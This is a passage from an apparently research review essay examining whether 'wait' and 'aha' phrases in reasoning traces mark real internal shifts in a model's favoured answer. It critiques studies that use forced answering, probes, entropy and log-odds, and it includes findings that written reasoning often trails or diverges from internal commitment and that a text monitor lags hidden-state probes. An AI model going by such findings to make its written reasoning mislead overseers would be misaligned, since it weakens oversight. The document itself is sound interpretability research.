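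AhaPro also compares a model's first preferred answer with its final answer in the same trace, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's data don't allow. According to the published counts, summed over all eleven models, the models corrected 115 of 1,560 wrong first answers and replaced 33 of 744 right ones with wrong ones. All eleven finished with more right answers than they started with, though for seven of them the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

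So changes of answer helped more often than they hurt, which seems to contradict d'Aliberti and Ribeiro. However, the models, tasks and comparisons differ. A trace that moves from one wrong answer to another counts against changing course when it is compared with traces that didn't change course, but not when it is compared with its own first answer. The second comparison is fairer to changes of course, although it still can't show what would have happened without them.

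### Why accuracy can't decide between the accounts

In a follow-up experiment, Guo and colleagues changed how readily models abandon an answer. They took traces in which a model had just noticed a conflict with its preferred answer, and let the model continue with or without its earlier reasoning. In both cases, the model still had the puzzle and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus stuck to its wrong answer in 34 of 60 cases with its earlier reasoning and in 15 without it. For Qwen 3.8 Max, removing the earlier reasoning reduced the number from 21 of 44 to 4.

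When the earlier reasoning was removed, the models changed their answers far more often, but mostly from one wrong answer to another. Qwen 3.7 Plus reached the right answer in 11 cases instead of 6, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 7 instead of 5, but neither difference is statistically significant. In cases where the preferred answer had been right, errors rose from 1 to 4 of 22 for one model and from 4 to 9 of 31 for the other. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed most of the intervention's effect on the models' behavior.

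The same thing can happen inside a single trace. Suppose the right answer was 12 in the trace that heads for 12, writes "wait" and ends at 15. The model's answer belief may still have jumped from 12 to 15 in the same step as the "wait", which would fit the report account. The "wait" would then be an accurate sign of a sudden internal change that was a mistake. If half of all such jumps led to a right answer and half led away from one, markers would have no overall relationship with accuracy, even if every one of them marked a real jump.

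D'Aliberti and Ribeiro's crossword results show that a small change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. The forced second attempt raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but it changed 5,380 answers from wrong to right and 5,004 from right to wrong, together about one in eight of all answers. Random sampling would have caused some of those changes anyway.

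Good accuracy is no better as evidence of a real internal change. If 15 was the right answer and the model had internally favoured it from the first line, a "wait" followed by 15 would still look like a successful correction. A human reader, GPT-4o and the AhaPro annotators would all have good reason to count it as an improvement, because the written reasoning moves from a wrong answer to a right one.

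The third condition in the formal definition of an "aha" moment requires a gain in accuracy. This is useful for studying whether models successfully correct themselves, which these small models rarely do, but it excludes any sudden, real change that is mistaken. Whether a change was abrupt depends on which answer the model favoured before and after the marker. Researchers can measure that by forced answering or from the model's hidden states, without knowing which answer is right.

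## Whether the answer settles suddenly inside the model

The word "wait" can mark a sudden change only if one occurs. Researchers can look for one by tracking answer belief through a trace and ignoring the markers. Two groups did this in 2026, and both described an abrupt transition. Their measurements show that much of the change often happens in a short stretch of the trace. They don't show that it happens in a single jump, because both groups used scales on which a steady change can look sudden.

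### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence where a model settles on its answer. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from Google. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, and sets of logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

Their method is forced answering, repeated after every sentence. They cut a trace of $n$ sentences after sentence $i$, closed the reasoning, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the model's confidence in its answer, $p_i$. The starting value $p_0$ is the confidence with no reasoning at all. The gain from each sentence, and the position of what they call the commitment boundary, are

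$$\Delta_i=p_i-p_{i-1},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\Delta_i.$$

The boundary is the sentence with the largest gain in confidence. Every trace has one, even if confidence rises steadily throughout, so a sudden change would show in how much the largest gain exceeds the others. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). Confidence was also usually close to its starting or final value, and rarely in between.

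The boundary often came well before the end of the trace. The Gemma model typically reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the test set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

For these figures, Scalena and colleagues excluded traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes sense for studying how reasoning changes an answer, but it removes many of the cases in which the model favours its eventual answer from the first line, so the results can't show how common those cases are.

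The definition of $p_i$ is also not entirely clear. The main text defines it as the probability of whichever answer is currently most likely, while an appendix describes it as the probability of the first token of the eventual answer. Under the first definition, the largest gain in the trace that goes from 12 to 15 might come when the probability of 12 rises. This probably doesn't change the main result, because in a later test on AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b gave its eventual answer in every retained trace when Scalena and colleagues cut the trace at the boundary.

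A large share of the gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500 went straight from no confident answer to the final one, which is closer to "I see" than to "wait, that's wrong". Other traces first passed through one or more confident guesses at a different answer, as the trace from 12 to 15 does. These traces were more than twice as long, at about 688 tokens against 306, and can contain several large changes of belief.

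Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to tell from the hidden states whether the model had no guess, a temporary guess or its final one. On MATH-500, the probe for gpt-oss-20b identified the exact boundary sentence in 27% of traces and the one for Qwen3-14B in 4%, though they usually detected the change later. The hidden states evidently carry information about whether the model has settled on an answer, but they are weaker evidence about how suddenly it settled, especially because the probes were trained on labels that came from forced answering.

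### The text after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues found that confidence stayed high after the boundary even when the model challenged or rechecked its work. They concluded that these steps have little or no influence on the final answer, and they call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal".

Part of this follows from the method, because the researchers located the boundary in completed traces. If a late check had overturned the answer, the largest gain for the new answer would usually have come during or after that check, and the boundary would have been placed there. The finding is how early the boundary tends to fall, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

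They tested the conclusion by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces, shifting each chosen number by 1 to 5. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it. It kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

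The comparison is a bit lopsided because the model could still read all the correct earlier working when the later numbers were wrong. Even so, corrupting half the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still using that text. A faulty check can change an answer even though a sound one may leave it unchanged. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later tokens as useless, and note that they measured only the answer a model gives when forced to give one.

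### From uncertainty to confidence

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar pattern by measuring the uncertainty in the model's answers. They stopped each trace at regular intervals, made the model answer, and averaged the entropy over the answer's tokens to get $\mathcal{H}_i$ at each stop $i$. They used 100 problems in mathematics, science, coding and logic, and tested Qwen3-14B, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

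They describe a high-entropy "Uncertainty Region" that gives way abruptly to a low-entropy "Confidence Region". For the smaller Qwen3, forced answers were right less than 20% of the time in the uncertain phase and more than 60% in the confident phase. Across the three models, the change came 30–34% of the way through traces on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones. Difficulty therefore mattered a lot here, whereas Scalena and colleagues found the choice of model mattered more.

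The averaged graph exaggerates how clean the transition is. Before averaging, Xu and colleagues lined up the traces at the point where each one's entropy fell most steeply. Any fluctuating series has a steepest fall somewhere, so this alignment guarantees a sharp drop in the average. The long flat stretches on either side of the drop are better evidence for two phases, because the alignment doesn't guarantee them.

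Individual traces are messier. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues checked which phase each entropy reading fitted better, using the ratio

$$Z_i=\log\frac{f_1(\mathcal{H}_i)}{f_0(\mathcal{H}_i)},$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the typical distributions of entropy in the uncertain and confident phases. A positive $Z_i$ means that the reading looks confident. For the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, only 36% of traces became confident once and stayed that way. Another 63% went back to looking uncertain at least once, and 1% never looked confident.

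That is a strict test, because a single uncertain reading is enough to put a trace in the 63%. Those traces had about 86 readings on average, at the main experiments' interval of one reading per 128 tokens. But many of the reversals can't have been just noise, because a confident forced answer in the middle of a trace is often not the model's final answer. When Xu and colleagues tried a competing method that stops at the first highly confident answer, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 41.0% on the traces in the 63%, but by only about three points on the clean traces.

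Entropy also doesn't distinguish certainty about 12 from certainty about 15. A model that switched from one to the other between two readings would show low entropy both times. Xu and colleagues mainly measured the end of indecision, which can happen without a change of answer.

### Commitment before the verdict

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked answer belief at every token in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, though on much simpler tasks. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model questions with two possible answers, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a short template that ended with yes or no.

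At each token $t$ before the verdict, they calculated the probability that the model would write each verdict if it came next. The difference between the logarithms is the log-odds:

$$\delta_t=\log P_t(\text{yes})-\log P_t(\text{no}),\qquad P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta_t}}.$$

The second formula compares yes only with no, ignoring everything else the model might write. A log-odds of 0 means yes and no are equally likely, and a log-odds of 2 means yes has 88% of their combined probability.

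Their definition of commitment is stricter than a large gain in confidence. With $a_t$ as the answer the model favours at token $t$, and $a^*$ as its eventual answer, the commitment time is

$$\tau_{\text{commit}}=\min\{t<\tau_{\text{onset}}:\ a_t=a^*,\ |\delta_t|\ge 2,\ a_s=a^*\ \text{for all } t\le s<\tau_{\text{onset}}\}.$$

Here $\tau_{\text{onset}}$ is the token at which the verdict becomes readable. The model counts as committed once it favours its eventual answer with at least 88% confidence and never switches again. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and $\tau_{\text{onset}}$.

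In the three versions of the even-or-odd task, the average lead was 17 to 20 tokens. It was 31 tokens in a task that asked which of two sums was larger. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more tightly controlled templates, the averages dropped to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for the even-or-odd task and 13.7 for the comparison task.

On the even-or-odd task, a lead of a few tokens is weak evidence of early commitment. In the original template, the model has to write whether the total is even or odd on the line before the verdict. Once it has written "even", it has already given the answer, but the program that looks for the verdict doesn't count it. The longer leads must begin before that line, so they do show some early commitment, but much of the rest is the model copying its own conclusion into the required format.

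The log-odds changed direction surprisingly often. In the basic even-or-odd task, the favoured answer switched about four times per trace. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that counted the model as committed once its log-odds passed 2 in either direction and the favoured answer was steady over the last three readings. The model met this rule almost immediately, before it had done any of the arithmetic. It would have given a fairly confident answer at that point, but that answer matched its eventual one only 52% of the time, which is about what chance would produce.

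### How a steady climb can look like a jump

The log-odds are useful because they don't flatten out near certainty as probabilities do. Suppose a model's log-odds in favour of 15 rise by exactly 6 after every sentence:

| Reading | Log-odds | Probability | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0.0001 | |
| 2 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.05 |

Each sentence contributed the same amount in log-odds, but the middle gain in probability is about 19 times as large as the ones on either side. Someone who saw only the probabilities would conclude that the third sentence caused nearly all of the increase.

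Log-odds are a natural scale for measuring a model's support for an answer. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting belief. A model's outputs are on a similar scale, because it scores each possible token and the difference between two scores is the log-odds between those tokens. Support for 15 could therefore grow at a constant rate while the model appears to switch suddenly from 12 to 15.

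The jump in probability reflects a real change in what the model would answer. At reading 2 it would almost certainly give some other answer, and at reading 3 it would almost certainly answer 15. But we can't tell from the probabilities alone whether something changed abruptly inside the model.

The same arithmetic applies to the typical figure of 4.6 that Scalena and colleagues found. If the log-odds rise from −5.1 to 5.1 in three equal steps, the probability rises from 0.6% to 99.4%, and the middle step raises it about 4.7 times as much as either of the others. A steady climb over three sentences can therefore produce this figure, but the figure does count against a much slower climb. If the log-odds rose evenly from −9 to 9 over twenty sentences, the largest gain in probability would be at most about 1.2 times the second largest.

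The bunching of confidence near 0% and 100% is also weaker evidence of a sudden change than it appears. Even if the log-odds rose evenly from −9 to 9, two-thirds of the readings would have a probability below 5% or above 95%.

### Who has measured log-odds

Scalena and colleagues report probabilities, and Xu and colleagues report entropy. Only Zhang and colleagues report log-odds along the model's own output. They plotted the median across traces and measured when the favoured answer became stable, but they didn't test whether the log-odds jump.

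Their figures allow a rough estimate of speed. They repeated the lead calculation with a log-odds threshold of 8 instead of 2, and the drop in average lead shows about how long the log-odds took to climb from 2 to 8. In probability, that would be a rise from 88% to 99.97%. The climb took one token in one version of the even-or-odd task, about four in the other two versions, and ten in the comparison task. A few of the comparison traces may never have reached 8, which would distort that last figure. So the model's support for an answer sometimes strengthened almost at once and sometimes took a quarter of its short response to do so.

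Other work has used related measures. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tracks changes in log-odds because they don't depend on where the model started, but the evidence comes from the prompt, not from the model's own reasoning. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows the log-probability of the final answer through a trace, layer by layer, but log-probability still flattens near certainty. In the example above, it would rise by 5.95, then 3.00, then 0.05, so the biggest change would seem to come from the second sentence instead of the third.

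### Step size and averaging

Wider gaps between readings make a change look sharper. Taking readings twice as often during the same steady climb, at log-odds of −9, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 9, would reduce the largest gain in probability from 0.91 to 0.45. Two consecutive gains would be that size, so the ratio of the largest to the second largest would drop from 19 to 1, although the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

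Scalena and colleagues took one reading per sentence and acknowledge that a model may commit to an answer partway through a sentence. Xu and colleagues used coarser blocks of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. A model can do a fair amount of algebra in that space, so a change that looks instantaneous on their graphs may have taken several steps.

Averaging across traces, by contrast, usually hides jumps. If ten traces each jump once but at different places, their average climbs smoothly. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) plots this kind of average for a model that reads images as well as text. The model's confidence in its eventual answer grew at much the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong, but the average can't show whether confidence grew gradually in any single trace. Xu and colleagues avoided this smoothing by lining traces up at their steepest change, but that alignment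 makes the change look more sudden than it is.

### How many traces are sudden

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, classified traces individually instead of averaging them. At each step of a trace, they had the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached the original answer. They called the rise in this count sudden if at least half of it occurred in one step.

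When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on reached a wrong answer, 59% of the traces climbed gradually and 24% suddenly. In 12.4%, the model already favoured the wrong answer at the start. With reasoning mode off, sudden climbs were slightly more common than gradual ones (48–56% against 39–46% across three model sizes). Long reasoning seems to spread the change out, but "gradual" is a broad category that would include a trace with three equal jumps.

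*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) similarly estimated the chance that a partial trace would lead to a correct answer. It describes very sharp spikes in this chance in some traces, and frequent drops where the model went off on a tangent.

Letting a model continue its reasoning is a different test from making it answer at once. Suppose a model has written "so I need 17 × 23" but hasn't yet done the multiplication. If forced to answer, it may well get it wrong, but if allowed to continue, it will almost always reach 391. The forced answer therefore changes suddenly when the model finishes the multiplication, even though the continuations almost always reached 391 before then. Some of the boundaries that Scalena and colleagues found may be sentences like "which gives 391", where the model completes a calculation or first states its result. The researchers don't separate those from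 sentences that contain a new idea.

Du and colleagues also measured change in probability. In their leading example, a step that flags a possible error in a point's coordinates raises the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%, a rise of 2.7 in log-odds. The change from reading 3 to reading 4 in the table above is more than twice as large in log-odds, though it looks negligible as a probability. Fifty continuations are too few to estimate log-odds near the extremes, because a chance of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in 10,000 will both usually produce no successes.

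### What a real jump would mean for "aha"

A better test would measure the log-odds at every token of ordinary reasoning traces, without averaging the measurements. Finding true jumps would remove one objection to the report and late-report accounts, which both depend on such jumps.

Researchers would still have to measure where markers such as "aha" fall relative to the jumps. Scalena and colleagues located the boundary from confidence alone, so the sentence there could be "aha" or an ordinary line of algebra.

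## Whether the phrases appear where the model's belief changes

Boppana and colleagues tracked two large models' beliefs about the answer and their use of "aha" phrases. The phrases were about twice as common in traces where the model was less sure of its answer, but they did not appear at a consistent point relative to shifts in its belief.

### Reading the favoured answer from hidden states

Boppana and colleagues studied the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question has four options, so a model's belief about the answer is a set of four probabilities. The researchers treated each paragraph of a trace as one step.

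They estimated the model's answer at each step using forced answering, a probe on the hidden states, and a monitor. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A".

The usual kind of probe, which reads one token's hidden state, hardly worked. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces, it predicted the eventual answer 31.85% of the time, against 28.24% for a probe trained on random answers. The researchers attribute this to R1 not keeping its favoured answer in every token's hidden state. This makes sense, because the model can retrieve the answer from an earlier token's stored state when it processes later ones. The hidden state at "wait" may therefore hold no readable trace of 12 or 15, even if the model has just switched between them.

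They therefore used an attention probe, which reads all the tokens so far and learns which ones to rely on. With $h_1,\dots,h_t$ as the hidden states at one layer, a basic probe of this kind computes

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}e^{q\cdot h_j}},\qquad P_t=\text{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i h_i\Big).$$

The learned vector $q$ sets the weight $\alpha_i$ of each token. The learned matrix $W$ turns the weighted average into four scores, and softmax converts those into probabilities for A, B, C and D. This probe was right 87.98% of the time on R1's MMLU traces.

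A probe like this learns to predict the trace's final answer, which may differ from the answer the model currently favours. It might learn that R1 tends to choose B on a certain kind of question, and predict B before R1 has worked anything out. The comparison with random answers doesn't rule this out, because no probe trained on random answers could do well on new questions. Forced answering is a better check. When the two methods disagreed early in R1's MMLU traces, the forced answer matched the final answer more often than the probe's prediction did. So R1 often would have given its final answer that early.

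Averaging over tokens could also make the probe register the change late, because tokens from where the model was reasoning toward 12 may still carry some weight in the average after it has switched to 15.

### When there is no shift to announce

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

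Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how steeply the accuracy curves of the probe and the monitor rose through the trace. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. A value near zero means that the two curves rose at about the same rate, though one could still have been well above the other throughout. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

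The monitor's prompt probably accounts for some of the difference on MMLU. Gemini had instructions not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. Someone who knew the subject could often have guessed R1's answer from the question alone.

Still, some traces are hard to interpret as anything but performance. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe assigned more than 90% probability to R1's eventual answer, B, at every step. A "wait" in such a trace doesn't mark a change in belief, so it is either an empty phrase or the start of a check that confirms the answer.

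Small models may have more changes in belief that these phrases could mark. On MMLU, the probe's accuracy was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88% for R1 itself. The smallest model's answer was nearly unpredictable at first and became predictable mainly in the second half of the trace.

### Markers in confident and less confident traces

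In a separate pass, Gemini labelled steps where the model changed course, which Boppana and colleagues call inflection points. The prompt described three kinds. Backtracks correct earlier reasoning ("No, that's wrong"), realizations bring a new insight ("I see now"), and reconsiderations question what came before ("Hmm"). The boundary between backtracks and reconsiderations is loose, since the prompt gives "Wait" as an example of the first and "But wait" as an example of the second.

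The researchers then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. For R1 on MMLU, these 215 of 522 traces contained 2.0 labelled markers per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, 124 of 514 traces met the criterion, and they contained 5.3 markers per 100 steps, compared with 9.6 in the rest.

| Markers per step | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
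|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The paper's abstract describes this result much more strongly, with inflection points occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. A ratio of about two doesn't support that. If R1's overall rate of 0.038 markers per step pools all the steps, the always-confident traces made up about 28% of the steps and contained about 15% of the markers, so the other traces had most of the markers partly because they had most of the steps.

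The other traces did not all contain large belief shifts either. That group would include, for example, a trace that rose gradually from 85% confidence to 95%. The claim is closest to true for GPT-OSS's realizations, which are the category in the table most like "aha" moments and were about six times as common in the less confident traces.

Even the twofold difference could be inflated, because Gemini was instructed to flag only "genuine course changes" and may have ignored any "wait" that led nowhere. If the empty-phrase account is right, confident traces should contain such "waits", so counting every use of the words would have been a fairer test of that account.

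Harder questions could also lower the model's confidence and produce more markers, even if no particular marker is linked to a particular shift in belief. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that R1 uses these phrases regardless of how sure it is, but much weaker evidence for the paper's statement that "when inflections appear, they are genuine". The markers in the 215 confident traces occurred while the model's belief about the answer was barely changing, and nobody has shown that the markers in the other traces occurred near a shift.

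### Which comes first

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether markers and belief shifts occur close together in time. They counted a belief shift whenever the probability of the probe's leading answer changed by 20 percentage points between neighbouring steps. They then checked whether a marker was more likely in the ten steps after a shift than in ten steps without a shift, and whether a shift was likewise more likely after a marker.

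For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a belief shift. Shifts were little or no more common after a marker than elsewhere. This order fits both the late-report account and the report account, because the ten-step window doesn't distinguish a marker immediately after a shift from one nine steps later.

Some of the doubling would appear even if markers were unrelated to shifts. A trace that stays above 90% can't contain a 20-point shift, so all the windows that follow a shift come from less confident traces, which have more markers anyway. The published rates imply that if R1's reconsiderations fell at random within each trace, they would still be about 1.2 times as common after a shift. But this bias would also affect the reverse test, where R1 showed little or no effect, so the tendency for markers to follow shifts is probably real.

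This pattern might only reflect timing, though. If R1 tends to settle on an answer early and double-check it late, markers will follow shifts without being reports of them. Comparing each marker with other steps at a similar point in the trace would help to test this.

According to the main text, the order reverses for GPT-OSS, and the phrases tend to come before belief shifts on both sets of questions. This would fit the trigger account, and the researchers suggest that writing the phrase "may drive rather than follow" the internal change. It would also fit a common cause, such as low confidence, that leads to both the phrase and the shift.

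But in the paper's own appendix, GPT-OSS on MMLU reconsidered more often after a shift, as R1 did. A reconsideration appeared in 59% of the windows after a shift and in 35% of the windows without one. The appendix also reports that markers predict later shifts under some settings. Both findings could hold for a model that wavers between answers. If a trace goes from 12 to 15 and back, with a "wait" at every turn, each marker follows one shift and precedes the next.

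On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no clear pattern, and GPT-OSS had more markers in windows without a shift than in those after one. The probes were less reliable here because they were trained on MMLU. They predicted R1's final answer 68% of the time and GPT-OSS's only 51%, so many of the apparent shifts may be probe errors.

The definition of a shift is also a problem. The appendix describes it as a change in the probe's top probability. Taken literally, that excludes a switch from 90% confidence in A to 90% confidence in B, which is a clear change of mind, because the top probability stays at 90%.

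Changing the window length or the 20-point threshold substantially altered the results, and the researchers reasonably concluded that markers and shifts had no consistent local relationship. Their evidence doesn't favour any one of the four accounts for either model.

### The Python tuple

One trace is an example of text that matches the model's belief. The MMLU question is what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3 if the tuple is `('abcd', 786, 2.23, 'John', 70.2)`. Python 2 would print the first item, `abcd`. In Python 3, `print` needs parentheses around what it prints, so the line gives an error and the correct answer is D, "None of the above".

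At the start of R1's trace, the probe predicted B, the Python 2 answer. Its confidence in B rose to about 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 turned to Python 3 and wrote about how the versions differ. The probe's prediction moved away from B around the same time, and R1's final answer and the probe's final prediction were both D.

This is the paper's best case for the report account, although Boppana and colleagues chose it as an illustration. It doesn't establish the cause. R1's belief may have changed before it wrote about Python 3, or it may have needed to write "Python 3" before its belief could change. The two possibilities would look the same with one reading per paragraph.

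Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% confidence would have given the answer B. Such cases must be uncommon on MMLU, since stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of R1's accuracy and used 80% fewer tokens.

### "Wait" on either side of a jump

*Oops, Wait* compares two 32-billion-parameter models built on the same Qwen2.5 base, R1-Distill and s1.1. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1 learned to reason from only about 1,000 traces generated by R1. The paper tests both models on problems from AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500.

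The researchers used forced answering at successive points in each trace and recorded the probability $p_t$ of the correct answer. They placed the jump at the step where the next four readings exceeded the previous four by the most:

$$t^*=\arg\max_t\left(\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_{t+k}-\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_{t-k}\right).$$

This jump separates the earlier "rethink" uses of "wait" from the later "recall" ones. Like the commitment boundary, it exists even when the climb is steady. If the climb lasts eight steps, $t^*$ falls somewhere in the middle, and a "wait" on the fourth step and one on the sixth could get different labels even though both occurred during the same gradual change.

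In R1-Distill, the nearest "wait" before the jump and the nearest one after it both tended to be close to the jump. The pattern in s1.1 was similar before the jump but quite different after it.

Closeness alone means little for such a common word. In R1-Distill's correct traces, "wait" had an average probability of 15.4% at the start of a paragraph, so about one paragraph in six or seven would open with it. Pick any point in a trace at random, and the next "wait" will be six or seven paragraphs away on average. The paper doesn't compare its distances with that kind of baseline. (The 15.4% is also about four times the rate at which Gemini flagged markers of any kind in R1's MMLU traces. The models and problems differ, but it suggests that Gemini passed over many uses of the word.)

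In R1-Distill, an early "wait" was about four times as likely as in s1.1 to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 points in the correct answer's probability. The model with less training, s1.1, wrote about one and a half times as many early "waits" but gained little from the reasoning that followed them.

If "wait" triggers re-examination, the re-examinations that follow early "waits" work in R1-Distill but mostly fail in s1.1. The word might also have no effect in either model. R1-Distill is better at solving these problems, so it should be more likely to reach the answer in any 384 tokens, whether or not they begin with "wait". The paper doesn't include stretches of the same length that begin with another word, which would have been a useful control.

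A "wait" that comes after the jump can't have triggered it. It may be a late report of the change, a confirming check or an empty phrase. Because the method follows only the correct answer, it can't show when the model switches from that answer to a wrong one. If 12 is correct, the trace that switches to 15 contains a large fall in $p_t$, but the formula identifies only the largest rise.

The researchers blocked each model from writing five words associated with its wrong answers. R1-Distill's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while s1.1's rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. R1-Distill may benefit more from these words, but both lists included "alternatively", "if" and "in" as well as "wait", so the effect of "wait" by itself is unknown. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis of its role is correlational.

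### How often text and belief move together

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, asked how often a model's text and its internal state reach an answer at the same time, without focusing on markers. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems.

They read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from any layer to get a probability for each possible next word. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's probability was above 0.3, and the text as committed once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. Their score is the share of steps on which the two measures agree. For example, if a model commits at step 4 of a ten-step trace but the answer first appears in the text at step 10, the measures agree on steps 1 to 3 and on step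 10, for a score of 40%.

The average was 61.9%. It is hard to say whether that is low, because two unrelated yes-or-no signals can agree half the time or more by chance. The scores also vary in ways that seem to have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5 scored about 90% with 7 billion parameters, 19% with 14 billion and 90% with 32 billion. This variation could reflect a real property of the models, but a measurement artifact seems more likely.

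The logit lens measures which token a hidden state points to, which is a weakness here because the next token at the end of a sentence is seldom the answer, however confident the model is. Li and colleagues compared it with two other ways of reading hidden states and describe it as conservative, meaning that it misses some commitments but rarely produces false positives.

Their programs flagged about 168,000 mismatches of five overlapping kinds. In 58.0% of them, the text and the internal reading disagreed while the internal reading hardly moved. Li and colleagues interpret these as reasoning written after the model had settled on its answer. That interpretation may be too strong, because in 85% of these mismatches the model had not settled on the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. In some, the correct answer may already have appeared in the text, perhaps as one option among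 several, while the logit lens reading stayed low.

Another 19.9% were large shifts in the internal reading with no change in whether the text had reached the answer. The text may still have signaled some of these shifts. If the model's belief jumps to 15 at "wait, that's wrong" and the text first mentions 15 six lines later, Li and colleagues would count the jump as hidden, but on the report account the phrase announced it. Their figures show that the text is an unreliable guide to when the answer formed, but they don't measure how often a marker accompanies the change.

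The study also found that agreement between text and belief tended to be lowest where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy the most (a correlation of −0.42). This is nearly the opposite of the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that text and belief separate mainly on easy questions. However, the correlation depends heavily on one set of planning problems and is no longer statistically significant with a rank-based measure.

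### Insights that leave the favoured answer unchanged

These methods all track belief about the final answer, so they can miss an insight about how to solve the problem. The quartic from DeepSeek's "aha" trace is a good example. It is awkward to solve for $x$ but only quadratic in $a$. Rearranged as

$$a^2-(2x^2+1)a+(x^4-x)=0,$$

it has the discriminant $(2x+1)^2$, so either $a=x^2-x$ or $a=x^2+x+1$, and both are easy to solve for $x$. A model that wrote "aha, solve for $a$ instead" would have had a real insight. If researchers forced it to answer at that moment, though, it might well get the problem wrong, because it would still have the algebra to do. Its answer belief would shift some lines later, when the solution appeared.

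The measurements would then date the change later than it happened. The marker would appear several steps before the measured belief shift, as the trigger account predicts, even though it accurately described a change that had just happened. A "rethink" in *Oops, Wait* could easily be such a case.

An insight may also leave the model's belief about the answer unchanged, for example if the model guessed correctly at the start and only later found an argument for its answer. The "aha" would then look like an empty phrase. This is more likely with multiple-choice questions, where a model can favour B for a bad reason, notice the mistake, find a good reason and still favour B. Some of the markers in R1's 215 confident traces may reflect insights of this kind, although MMLU mostly tests recall and leaves less room for insights about method than a competition problem does.

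Corrections to intermediate steps can go undetected in the same way. Suppose a model's leading answer is 12 when it detects a sign error early in its working. The error casts doubt on 12 but doesn't reveal the right answer. The attention probe might register a drop in confidence, while the correct answer's probability, which is all *Oops, Wait* tracks, might not change until the model has redone the calculation.

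Letting the model continue many times from each step, as Du and colleagues did, would catch some of this, but Boppana and colleagues point out that doing so thoroughly takes too much compute for models as large as theirs. Training probes to predict the method in use or an intermediate value, instead of the final answer, would take less compute, but researchers would first have to label the methods or values in every trace.

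## What inside the model makes it write "wait"

If markers like "wait" don't reliably accompany belief shifts, something else must determine where they appear. There is decent evidence that models mostly pick up the word as a habit of style, from training text that was full of it, but that how likely they are to write it at a given point depends on their hidden states.

### A learned habit

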